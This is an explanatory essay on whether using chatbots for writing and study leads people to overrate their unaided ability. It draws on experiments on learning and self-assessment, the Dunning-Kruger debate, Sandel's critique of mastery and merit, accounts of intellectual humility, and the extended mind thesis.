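# Whether AI-assisted writing and study produce a false sense of mastery

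## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Students and professional writers now use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT to draft essays, solve mathematics problems and write programs. Critics worry that the work improves while the user's own skill stalls or declines, and that the user then takes the quality of the work as proof of ability. People have a false sense of mastery when results they achieved with AI lead them to believe their unaided ability is higher than it is. Defenders reply that skill with a tool is real skill, or that the outcome depends on how people use it. The dispute mixes claims about performance, belief and moral merit, and a single case helps to separate them.

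A first-year history student writes her weekly essays with a chatbot. She pastes in the question, asks for an outline and then a draft, changes some sentences and hands in the result. Her marks climb from middling to good. By the summer she thinks of herself as a strong writer, seldom admits that a topic is beyond her, and feels that she has earned her place on the honours list. A critic who sees a false sense of mastery here, with everything that is supposed to follow from it, is making five claims:

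1. AI raises her *assisted performance*, which is how well she does with AI available.
2. Her *unaided ability*, which is how well she does on such a task without AI, falls or fails to grow.
3. She credits the result to herself and overestimates her unaided ability.
4. She acknowledges her limits less.
5. She regards her success as self-made and deserved.

Evidence that a student's marks rose while her skill stalled would not show that she had a false sense of mastery, because she could know that both had happened. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review for Microsoft by Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, describes university students who worried about losing their skills in exchange for speed. It also describes experiments in which people who researched a topic only through AI summaries felt less ownership of their knowledge and writing than people who used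 ordinary search. A student who thinks the chatbot did most of the work may have a better essay and a weaker skill without being mistaken about either.

An earlier step in the chain can also fail, because using AI can improve both people's assisted work and what they know without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. Graders rated that group's essays higher. The group also scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's average of 56.3 percent on a test that everyone then took without AI.

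The later steps don't follow from overestimation either. The history student might overrate her prose and still readily say that she knows nothing about medieval taxation. *Intellectual humility* means noticing one's intellectual limitations and responding to them appropriately. One visible form is *suspending judgement*, or declining to answer because one does not know enough. She might also judge her ability accurately and still believe that she deserves her marks, because she thinks directing a chatbot well is work. *Credit* is the praise a person is due for an outcome because of their talent, effort or choices. *Desert* is the stronger claim that a person morally merits the rewards of what they did. Some critics also use two terms from the philosopher Michael Sandel. *Giftedness* is the fact that our talents are not wholly our own doing, and *hyperagency* is the ambition to bring everything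 about ourselves under our own control. A survey can establish whether the student feels she deserves her marks, but no test score can settle the ethical question of whether she does.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The claim about unaided ability covers two harms. *Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. Researchers often call both "deskilling", as *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) does. One case it cites is deskilling in the narrow sense: after months of examining patients' bowels with AI assistance, experienced endoscopists detected fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. The history student's risk is never-skilling, because she had little essay-writing skill to lose.

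The difference determines what kind of test is needed. The endoscopists had an earlier detection rate, so a decline could be measured against it. The student has no earlier level to fall from, and her unaided writing may even improve a little over the year while falling well short of what she would have reached without AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, conjectures that never-skilling is less visible than deskilling because assessments that assume prior competence do not detect that a skill was never learned. The paper also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees. Getting that evidence would require a comparison with similar people who learned without AI.

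Critics attribute both harms to *outsourcing*, which means having AI do a task rather than help with it. The difference depends on how a person uses the tool, so the same chatbot can be used either way. The history student outsources when she asks for a draft. If she wrote the draft herself and asked where its argument was weakest, she would be getting help. In the terms that Maier and colleagues use for mathematics, asking for a complete solution removes much of the practice, while asking how to approach the problem preserves it.

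### Two ways of misjudging oneself

*Self-assessment* is a person's own estimate of how well they do. A student who uses AI can estimate both the mark her chatbot essay will get and the mark she would get in an exam without AI. She can misjudge one without misjudging the other, and only overestimating the exam mark counts as a false sense of mastery. For example, she might expect 72 for the essay and get 72, then expect 70 in the exam and get 50. Or she might think a mediocre chatbot essay is brilliant while knowing that she could not have written even that alone.

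Most studies measure only one of the two errors. The Microsoft review has an example of each. In a study by Urban and colleagues, students misjudged work they had done with AI. They were asked to improve a toy, and those who found ChatGPT most useful overestimated the quality and originality of their designs the most. In a study by Lehmann and colleagues, students misjudged their own skill. After working with a chatbot, students learning Python rated their skills higher than their graded final assignment justified. The headline "AI makes people overconfident" would fit either result, so readers couldn't tell from it which error the researchers observed.

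Judging one's own mastery is part of *metacognition*, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking and knowledge. *Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. For example, a well-calibrated person who reports 70 percent confidence across a set of judgements gets about 70 percent of them right (Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). Koch's "decoupling" model treats output, understanding, calibration and self-assessment as quantities that can move separately. Koch points out that AI makes calibration harder because a chatbot removes a signal of the writer's ability. Without tools, a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's, so she can tell from it roughly where she stands.

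### The measure that the claim requires

Let B be the unaided ability that a person believes they have, and U the unaided ability that they actually have, both on the same scale. B − U is then the amount by which they overestimate themselves. The critics' claim is causal, so the quantity that matters is a difference between two such gaps:

effect of AI = (B − U among users) − (B − U among comparable non-users)

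The following numbers are invented, with ability scored out of 100.

| | B (believed) | U (actual) | B − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| Non-user | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| Effect of AI | | | 15 |

The user overestimates herself by 20 points, but a similar person who never used a chatbot overestimates himself by 5, so only 15 points can be attributed to AI. Of those 15, 10 come from the user rating herself higher than the non-user rates himself, and 5 come from her being worse than he is.

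A test of the claim needs to include non-users, because people misjudge themselves even without AI, and by amounts that vary with the task. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), 3,515 people took a 20-question grammar test without AI. They scored 10.2 on average but thought they had scored 12.5. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022), 665 economics students slightly underestimated their statistics grades, predicting 38.6 on average and receiving 39.8. If AI users overrated their grammar scores by two points out of 20, they would be no more overconfident than the people who took the grammar test without AI.

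The word "comparable" is just as important. Students who rely heavily on chatbots may have been weaker or more confident to begin with, and random assignment is the surest way to rule that out. Maier and colleagues ran most of the necessary experiment. In their study, 704 participants practised fraction arithmetic, some with a chatbot and some in a control group without one, and then everyone took a test unaided, which gives U for both groups. They preregistered two outcomes, requests for complete answers and test performance, and neither is a self-estimate. They could have measured B by asking each participant before the test how many questions they expected to get right.

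Contractor and Reyes come closer. Before the unaided test, their students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10. The control group averaged 4.8, and the students with access to AI averaged 0.1 lower, a statistically negligible difference. The ratings are out of ten and the test scores are percentages, so subtracting one from the other would not give B − U in points. The direction is still informative, because the students with access to AI scored higher on the test without having rated their knowledge higher. But the study covered one short session on one topic, and students who write essays every week for a year have much longer to form a view of their own ability.

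### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Discussions of AI and overconfidence often invoke the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people with the least skill at a task overestimate themselves the most. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported a test of logical reasoning in which participants in the bottom quarter scored at around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. The two psychologists explained this by proposing that judging an answer draws on the same knowledge as producing it. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) calls this the dual-burden account. On this account, a person who cannot write a grammatical sentence will also struggle to notice the errors in her own.

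Part of the pattern, and perhaps most of it, comes from arithmetic. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, by McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), over 2,000 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter scored about 35 percent and the top quarter about 55 percent, but visitors at every level rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. Subtracting scores from ratings makes the weakest appear to overestimate themselves by 35 points and the strongest by only 15, although neither group showed more insight than the other. Some people also land in the bottom group through bad luck with the questions, so a sensible estimate of their own ability looks inflated. The limits of the scale contribute too, since a student heading for a score near zero has little room to guess too low. Magnus and Peresetsky found that a statistical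 model with these limits and random error, but no psychological factors, fitted their students' predictions almost perfectly.

Researchers disagree about what remains once they have dealt with these problems. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh and colleagues sorted 151 participants by their results on one set of visual puzzles, then measured their performance and confidence on another. Weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as the dual-burden account predicts, but they were also less confident overall, and differences in insight did not produce the overestimation. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) report a result closer to the original account. In their English test of 383 undergraduates, low performers were highly confident in both correct and incorrect answers. Some researchers now think the reverse of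 the popular version is true. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, when Chris Dawson and David de Meza corrected for randomness in both scores and predictions, the most able people were the most overconfident.

The best evidence for a real difference in insight comes from Jansen and colleagues, who ran two studies of about 3,500 people each. They compared two models. In the first, everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether an answer was right, and in the second, people with higher scores misjudge less often. The second model fitted better for both grammar and logic, but the difference it implies is modest. In grammar, the estimated rate of misjudgment falls from 45 percent at the very bottom of the scale to 35 percent at the very top.

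Dunning (2022) argues in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* that people face the consequences of misjudging their own performance, whatever causes the misjudgement. Of 95 medical students in a resuscitation class, 36 failed, and only three of those 36 realised they had failed before they saw a video of themselves.

A study that sorts chatbot users by test score and finds the weakest the most overconfident shows very little, because the same score is used both to sort the users and to measure their overconfidence. Comparing randomly assigned groups is much safer, since luck and habitual optimism affect users and non-users alike and largely cancel out. McIntosh and colleagues would go further and abandon difference scores altogether as measures of self-insight, and one part of their objection also applies to B − U. Suppose that everyone, user or not, simply guesses 65. With the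 invented abilities above, the user's gap is 10 points and the non-user's is 5, so the formula gives an effect of 5 points even though AI changed nobody's opinion of themselves. The user has failed to notice a weakness, which can hurt her in an exam, but her success with the chatbot has not inflated her self-image, which is the effect critics allege. To distinguish the two, researchers have to report B and U separately, and preferably ask people how sure they are of each answer as well as what they think their total score is.

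## The argument that AI help makes people forget their limits

Critics of AI think a false sense of mastery can do moral harm as well as hurt exam results. They argue that people who mistake help for ability lose sight of how much they owe to luck and to other people, and so become less humble and less generous. Many of the ideas behind this argument come from an older debate about genetic engineering, above all from Michael Sandel's *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), a magazine essay that he expanded into a book in 2007.

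### Sandel on giftedness and mastery

Sandel asks what would be wrong with genetic enhancements for strength, memory or height if they were safe and available to everyone. He thinks the usual objections fail. Enhancement wouldn't make sport unfair, because some athletes have always had better genes than others. It wouldn't take away children's freedom to choose their own traits, because no child has ever had that freedom. He is troubled by the attitude that enhancement expresses and encourages. He calls it the drive to mastery, an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes. He thinks people with this ambition stop appreciating their talents as gifts.

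Sandel gives effort less weight than one might expect. He points out that nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract. We admire athletes partly for gifts they did nothing to earn, and he thinks this embarrasses people who want to believe that success comes from effort alone.

Sandel then considers what would happen if people could choose their own talents, or their children's. He argues that they would become less humble. Parents now learn to live with what they did not choose, because they care deeply about their children and cannot order the kind they want. People would also be responsible for more, which Sandel regards as a burden. A coach who can now blame a player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel reports that players on some professional teams already criticised teammates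 for "playing naked", which meant taking the field without stimulants.

The last loss is solidarity. Healthy people subsidise the sick through insurance partly because nobody knows in advance who will fall ill. Sandel argues that successful people similarly have a reason to share what they earn, because their talents are good fortune. If they had chosen those talents, they would find it easier to think they owed nothing to anyone.

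### Doing too little and claiming too much

Sandel also discusses a simpler explanation, that enhancement bothers us because it erodes human agency. The more a drug contributes to a home run, the more our admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist. Sandel finds some merit in this explanation but thinks hyperagency is the deeper danger, and he describes enhancement as a kind of "high-tech striving".

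One complaint critics make about AI is that its users do too little themselves. A history student who has a chatbot draft her essays, for example, misses the work that would have taught her to write. The philosophers Aylsworth and Castro argue that undergraduates have a duty to themselves not to use ChatGPT to write humanities papers. Ferdman (2025) argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that much of the value of an achievement lies in exercising human capacities, so reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter lacks most of what makes climbing it worthwhile.

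Critics can also say that users claim too much, as when a student sees an essay she produced with a machine as evidence of her own talent. This is a different criticism from saying that users do too little. The student could do too little without claiming too much if she told everyone that the chatbot wrote the essay. A novelist who works ten hours a day and uses AI only to tighten her sentences might claim too much if she took all the praise for the style, even though she does plenty of work. The remedies differ because the student needs more practice, while the novelist needs to be more honest about where her sentences came from.

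Only the charge of claiming too much has much to do with Sandel's main worry, and even that connection is loose, because a student who avoids an evening's work is not trying to remake human nature. Critics who complain that AI removes the struggle from writing also rely on a regard for effort that Sandel thinks is already excessive. They can still use his idea that people who lose sight of giftedness come to think of themselves as self-made.

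### The belief that success is one's own doing

Sandel developed that thought in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), a book about the attitudes of people who do well in competitive societies. When he accepted a prize in 2026, he described a growing assumption that the success of those who land on top "is their own doing", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Michael Sandel saw it coming* (2026). He answered that teachers, family, peers and surroundings all contribute. He wants young people to work hard at developing their talents and to acknowledge their luck.

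In an interview with the magazine Noema, Sandel argued that a perfect meritocracy would make the attitude worse, because the winners could tell themselves that everyone had a fair chance and they won. One of his proposals is to choose Harvard's students at random from all applicants above a minimum standard. Lenfield (2020) explains in *Michael Sandel's "The Tyranny of Merit" reviewed by Spencer Lenfield* that the lottery should teach students humility and free them from the illusion that admission measures their personal worth.

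A critic of AI can build on this. If every student has access to the same chatbot, the one who gets the best marks can say that the others had the same help and used it badly. She may have had a better school and more free time, but those advantages are easier to overlook when everyone can use the same tool. Students could also be held responsible for more, as Sandel describes in sport. A student who writes slowly without AI and gets a lower mark might be told that she has only herself to blame.

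In his book on genetics, Sandel imagines a future in which the self-made man is no longer a myth, because people really have chosen their talents. His book on merit describes people who believe the myth although it is false. AI users resemble these people. The history student is less self-made now that her essays depend on a chatbot, the people who built it and the writers whose text it learned from. So the critics have to show that AI gives people a false belief about themselves, not that it gives them real control over their talents.

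### The argument step by step

Sandel has written and spoken about AI mainly in other contexts. Center for Humane Technology's *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* presents his views on what happens to people and to democracy when people lose their role at work. He discussed inequality and the dominance of market values with the economist Daron Acemoglu, in a conversation summarised in the Berggruen Institute's *Michael Sandel Interview in Project Syndicate*. Nobody appears to have published the full argument about writers and students who use chatbots, so it has to be reconstructed from parts. One part comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, which suggests that AI might enable people to behave as if they had been cognitively enhanced.

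1. What a person achieves always depends partly on talents, luck and help that she did not produce.
2. Awareness of this dependence keeps people humble about their abilities and willing to share the rewards of success.
3. A chatbot lets a person produce, quickly and under her own name, work that is beyond her unaided ability.
4. People who regularly produce such work come to treat it as a measure of themselves and notice their limits less.
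5. Regular use of AI therefore weakens people's awareness of their dependence, and with it their humility and generosity.

Few people would dispute that achievement depends partly on luck and help, or that chatbots can produce better essays than many of their users could write. The argument also depends on two more contestable claims about psychology, that awareness of dependence makes people humble and generous, and that AI use reduces this awareness. Sandel supports the link between luck and humility with argument and examples, but his wording in *The Tyranny of Merit* is cautious. Sapir's *The Limits of Meritocracy* quotes his statement that a lively sense of the contingency of our lot "can inspire a certain humility". A person might also know that she was lucky and still keep everything she earns.

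### What humility requires

Judging whether AI makes people less humble requires an account of how people should respond to their limitations. In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) define the trait as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes and weak skills. Paying proper attention means that a limitation comes to mind when it matters. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it, attributing its bad effects to it, admitting it to others when appropriate, caring about it, and regretting it without becoming hostile.

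On this account, a person can be humble without having a low opinion of herself, and an accurate opinion is not enough to make her humble. Whitcomb and colleagues give two examples of people who are aware of their limitations but don't own them. A new associate dean knows that he is terrible at budgets, but he overspends drastically and blames his staff. A student freely admits that he can't construct an essay, but he doesn't care.

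Critics could use the indifferent student to make a stronger case. Suppose the history student knows exactly how poorly she writes without help, but has stopped minding because the chatbot writes for her. She has no false sense of mastery, though she may still have become less humble. If so, studies showing that AI users judge their unaided ability correctly would not be enough to answer the critics.

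A defender of AI could reply that it is sometimes right not to mind a limitation. Whitcomb and colleagues say that a person who is old and feeble may do better to accept a limitation than to fight it. Someone with good glasses has little reason to regret her poor eyesight. Whether a writer with a good chatbot is in the same position depends on what she needs to be able to do without it, and on whether skill in using it should count as her own.

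The account raises another difficulty for the critics, because it suggests that humble people ask for help. Whitcomb and colleagues think it plausible that humble people will say "I don't know" more often, defer to people who lack their weaknesses, and seek help from other sources. A student who asks a chatbot to check her grammar because she knows it is poor is behaving this way. Whitcomb and colleagues do not claim to have verified these predictions, which are also only about how humble people behave. The critics need evidence about how using AI affects humility.

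Most people already struggle to tell what they know from what they don't. In *Generative AI Devalues the Virtue of Humility*, Graeff (2025) argues that generative AI lets them use knowledge that is beyond them without helping them recognize this, and creates the illusion that their own experience and education need not limit them. Graeff especially worries about losing the benefits of humility, because people who are aware of their limitations are more open and tolerant, admire what others can do, and seek out collaborators from different backgrounds.

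Graeff's short essay offers no data, and its conclusion is conditional. Graeff fears what will happen if designers build interfaces that hide users' lack of knowledge and ability, which allows for interfaces that reveal it instead. Graeff also groups together several qualities that may change independently. Whitcomb and colleagues treat open-mindedness as a separate virtue from humility, and Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, argues that some of the considerate behaviour people associate with humility comes from other virtues. A student might therefore lose interest in talking to classmates while remaining well aware of what she doesn't know, so a survey that found her less curious about other people would not show that she had become less humble.

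### How doing too little could lead to claiming too much

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between internal and external goods can connect the two complaints about AI users. In *After Virtue* he describes *practices*, activities such as chess or portrait painting that have their own standards of excellence. People can get a practice's *internal goods*, such as a certain kind of tactical awareness in chess, only by taking part in it according to those standards. *External goods*, such as money and status, are available in many ways. *Missing the point?*, a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies the distinction to students. Those who use AI uncritically may still get a degree, as plagiarists once did, but they miss the intellectual formation and judgement that the work was supposed to develop. For a related reason, Herzog (2026), in *The text is not the product*, welcomes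 the way AI forces academics to reconsider their assumption that their job is to produce texts and to teach students to produce them.

This complaint about doing too little bears on humility because taking up a practice requires people to submit to its standards, often under the guidance of someone more experienced. If the history student had struggled through her own draft and her tutor had criticized it in detail, she would have learned what a good historical argument looks like and how far hers fell short. When the chatbot writes the draft, the tutor is criticizing the chatbot's work, and the student can dismiss the criticism.

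Ferdman adds that people learn to value a skill through the same long process by which they acquire it, so someone who has developed a skill only shallowly has not learned to value its higher levels. If that is right, a student who outsources her essays may come to think that fluent prose is all there is to good history. The idea resembles the dual-burden account of the Dunning-Kruger effect. However, while a student who doesn't know the standards will probably overrate the chatbot's essay, she won't necessarily overrate what she could write without it.

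Neither Ferdman nor *Missing the point?* puts all the blame on students. Ferdman thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to resist deskilling through willpower when the tools around them encourage it. *Missing the point?* notes that many students see university mainly as a route to a job, and that universities did not create this attitude alone. These points matter because the moral argument can easily sound like a complaint about lazy or conceited young people.

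MacIntyre's later book *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) argues that human beings rely on others in infancy, illness and old age, and learn to reason for themselves only with the help of parents and teachers. MacIntyre counts acknowledging this dependence among the virtues. He sees nothing shameful in needing help, but thinks it a fault to consider oneself self-sufficient. Applied to AI, this means that the history student does not lack humility merely because she relies on a chatbot. Her humility depends on whether she recognises what she relies on, and on whether the chatbot has replaced people she would have learned from.

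### Is it wrong to want mastery?

Sandel's critics have mostly attacked his claims about the drive to mastery. The philosopher Frances Kamm denies that a desire for mastery makes an action wrong. She points out that people can want mastery for different reasons, as Kurtulmuş (2018) explains in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*. Someone who wants it as a means to a good end, such as curing a disease, values something outside her own will. Someone who wants mastery for its own sake, but also wants other things, can still be glad of good things that come without effort. Kamm then imagines a scientist who looks for a cure for congenital blindness but cares only about mastering nature. We may not admire him, but he does nothing wrong by looking for the cure.

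Allen Buchanan's main objection is that people who seek enhancement usually want an advantage in one area of life, not mastery over everything. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) describes two of his examples. One man having his eyes corrected asks for better than perfect vision because he likes watching birds, and other people want to be better with numbers so that they can do more at work. Buchanan adds that even people who lived for 400 years with enhanced minds would still be vulnerable to disasters and other people's actions, so they would have plenty of reasons to feel that they didn't control their lives.

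In the 2007 book, Sandel replied to Kamm that he had never claimed that everyone who uses enhancement desires mastery. He was concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being", and with how it would affect practices such as parenting, sport and social insurance. Kurtulmuş finds the part about social practices unconvincing, partly because two people with identical talents can fare very differently. Even with perfect control over genes, successful people would still have good luck to acknowledge.

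These objections damage Sandel's argument more than the argument about AI, which does not depend on anyone wanting mastery. The history student may want only a decent mark and a free evening, and still end the year with an inflated opinion of herself. Buchanan considers a version of Sandel's argument that is closer to the one about AI, in which the harm comes from people *believing* that they have mastered life's contingencies. He answers that this predicts a mass delusion and that Sandel would need to provide evidence for it. It is fair to ask AI's critics for evidence too. They can start with the more modest claim that people who use AI overrate particular skills. But a student who overrates her essay writing may still remember what she owes to her parents and teachers, so the critics would need separate evidence that she forgets it.

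Buchanan also notes that people have accused every kind of technology of encouraging users to overestimate their control. The accusation is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories and make them think they know much when they know little. Few people now think writing was a mistake, which is a reason for caution about the new accusation but does not refute it. Unlike a book, which gives readers information, a chatbot can give them a finished essay to hand in under their own names.

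Guy Kahane's *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011) defends enhancement against Sandel, but critics of AI could use one of its ideas. Kahane argues that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness, the refusal to accept any limit on one's will. A person can only master something that resists her, and the struggle makes her more aware of a world outside herself. People risk losing that awareness when they get everything they want immediately. Kahane's example is a spoiled child whose every wish comes true. The world is as resistant to him as to anyone else, but he has lost sight of this.

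On this view an accomplished writer is in little danger, because she has learned from years of failed sentences how hard writing is. A student who receives a finished draft within seconds is more like the spoiled child. She is no better at writing than before, but nothing reminds her of that. Critics who adopted Kahane's idea would object that chatbots give people the results of mastery without the experience of falling short, and would no longer have to object to mastery itself. They would also have to admit that this is less true of a student who argues with the chatbot's suggestions, rejects most and rewrites the rest.

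### Does AI make dependence easier to see?

A different objection is that AI could teach people humility by showing them how much they depend on help. Talent and upbringing are easy to overlook because a person has never been without them. A chatbot is visibly separate from its user and usually keeps a record of what it contributed, so the history student can scroll up and see which paragraphs she did not write.

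Yoo and Lee come close to this objection in *Reassembling 'Merit' in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that merit was never simply the property of an individual, since it arises from relations between people, tools and institutions. Generative AI could reveal this by blurring the line between a person's skill and a machine's contribution. If they are right, AI might have some of the effect that Sandel hopes an admissions lottery would have.

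The objection is stronger when AI is compared with other kinds of help. Pickard (2026), who teaches at a university, remembers panicking as a student when crucial books were missing from the library, while better-off friends bought them. Pickard thinks many of today's students are in a similar position. Buying books or hiring a private tutor can improve a student's essays without anyone asking whether the work is really hers. People who worry that chatbot users will think themselves self-made should worry at least as much about students with expensive tutors. Sandel does worry about them, and he sees test coaching and pushy parenting as part of the same problem as genetic enhancement.

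There are also signs that AI can make people feel inferior. First Things' *Living by Proxy in the Age of AI* recalls the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in the 1950s of "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel when their own inventions outdo them. A student who feels this about her chatbot is unlikely to boast about her writing. But this embarrassment is not the same as humility, which Whitcomb and colleagues place between arrogance and servility. A servile person sees little in herself except limitations.

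*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) offers more direct support. Its main finding is that reflective dialogue with AI can change people's general readiness to recognise that they may be wrong, which is widely thought to be hard to change. If a conversation with AI can cultivate humility, AI need not make people less humble. But a dialogue meant to make people reflect on their beliefs is very different from asking for a finished essay, so we can infer little about the history student from this result.

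Critics reply that a student who sees the help when it arrives may not remember it later. She knows in October that the chatbot wrote her draft, but by June she has a transcript full of good marks with only her name on it. Critics add that she may have reasons to hide her use of AI. Pickard writes that using AI marks a person in academia in the same way as voting for Brexit. A student who hides her use for fear of that reaction may judge her own ability accurately, but she is not admitting her limitations to others, which is part of owning them.

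The critics' best reply is that the debts Sandel and MacIntyre want people to acknowledge are mostly debts to other people. A student who asks a tutor to explain something has to reveal her ignorance, and may feel grateful to the tutor afterwards. When she asks a chatbot, nobody has to find out that she didn't know. She might be fully aware that she relies on a machine and still lose the habit of turning to other people, which is the loss Graeff fears. This reply is weaker for students like Pickard's if no tutor has time for them and their only alternative to the chatbot is no help.

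The objection and the argument imply opposite things about how users will regard their work. The experiments described earlier, in which people who relied on AI summaries felt less ownership of their knowledge and writing, fit the objection better. But those experiments do not show how a student would feel after a year of good marks, and the winners Sandel describes have had much longer than that to forget the help they received.

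## The argument that skill with a tool is still one's own skill

Defenders of AI can accept that the history student writes badly without a chatbot and still deny that this matters much. When people say they can calculate, navigate or write, they usually mean with their usual equipment, and nobody thinks less of a navigator for needing a chart. The defenders argue that if the student can reliably produce good essays with a chatbot, she is right to think she can produce good essays.

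### The complaint about writing

Defenders often begin with the warning about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*, which Socrates attributes to Thamus, an Egyptian king who is unimpressed when the god Thoth offers him writing. Socrates adds his own objection that written words say the same thing to everyone, wise or foolish, and cannot answer a reader's questions. In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) points out that we know about this complaint only because Plato wrote it down. Writing later made commentary, jurisprudence, reliable history and science possible.

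Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken people's memories. Bards once memorized whole epics, and few people can do that now. The example shows that a new tool can be worth the loss of a skill, but not that it always is. As Berg (2025) writes in *ai threatens our ability to understand*, great gifts have often brought great losses, and we always have to ask whether they are worth it.

The example helps defenders less with Thamus's other complaint, that readers will think themselves wiser than they are. The achievements of literate societies show that people gained something in return for weaker memories, but not that readers judge their own understanding accurately. Appiah thinks reading lets people nod along with a brilliant author without ever testing themselves. But Socrates's own objection, that a written text can't answer questions or adjust to its reader, is weaker against a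 chatbot, which can do both and which a student can keep questioning until she understands.

### Otto's notebook

Defenders can draw on the *extended mind thesis*, the claim in Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) that objects outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head but about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time needed to choose the button, and players often turn it on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that we have no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

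They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. Four features of the case support this conclusion:

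1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, but they conclude that Otto himself is a combination of a biological organism and outside resources. If the same is true of the history student and her chatbot, her claim "I can write a good essay" is about the combination and may well be correct.

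If a student correctly predicts her mark for an essay written with the chatbot, defenders of the extended mind thesis would say that she has judged her own performance correctly. But if she expects to do as well in an exam without AI and does much worse, she has misjudged her unaided ability, and the thesis doesn't change that. Similarly, if Otto thought he could find the museum without his notebook, he would be wrong even if the notebook is part of his mind. Defenders can still argue that the student's unaided ability is unimportant.

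### Clark on generative AI

Downes (2025) quotes an interview in which Clark predicts that people will soon routinely extend their minds with more personalised AI. For Clark, this requires the outside information to be properly integrated with what the brain already knows.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model could itself be extended. They linked one of OpenAI's GPT models to a database of 58 publications by Clark. For each question, a separate program searched the database and gave the model the relevant passages. They concluded that the model was not extended in the way Otto is, mainly because the separate program started each search, whereas Otto opens his own notebook. Not all three thought this difference mattered. The objection does not apply to the history student, because she decides when to consult the chatbot.

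They also imagine that Inga uses a notebook even though she could have remembered the address. They see no reason to deny that this is extended thinking, just as someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper may also be able to do it in her head. Otto could not manage without a notebook, but his use of one counts as extended thinking too. So even if a chatbot is part of a student's mind, we still don't know whether she could write the essay without it.

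### Does a chatbot meet the conditions?

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail their conditions unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. A student with a chatbot on her phone can easily meet the conditions of constant use and easy access, but automatic acceptance is more of a problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically accept a language model's output, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended".

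A student who hands in a chatbot's draft without reading it treats the chatbot much as Otto treats his notebook, unlike a student who checks every claim. The theory would then give the careless student the better claim to the chatbot's abilities, which is awkward for its defenders. But she differs from Otto in that he learned the address and wrote it down himself, whereas she has never considered the chatbot's sentences.

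Chatbots may also do too much by themselves to count as extensions of the user's mind. The philosopher Sven Nyholm's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* reports that Karina Vold sees some AI systems as extensions of the mind, but thinks this description fits less well the more independently a system works. Chalmers raised the same doubt about ChatGPT in a 2024 talk described in Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers*, saying that social AI systems would "decreasingly extend the mind" as they became more like agents. If so, better AI would weaken the defenders' case, because a system that can research and write an essay from a single request needs less from the student.

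Defenders can answer by relaxing the conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* favours José Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of "AI extenders", which does not require automatic acceptance. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of extended mind theory, in which a tool need not do what the brain does but can complement it. On this view, a student who argues with a chatbot about her interpretation of a source might be thinking in a way that neither memory nor a notebook would allow. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place such work between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend into outside tools.

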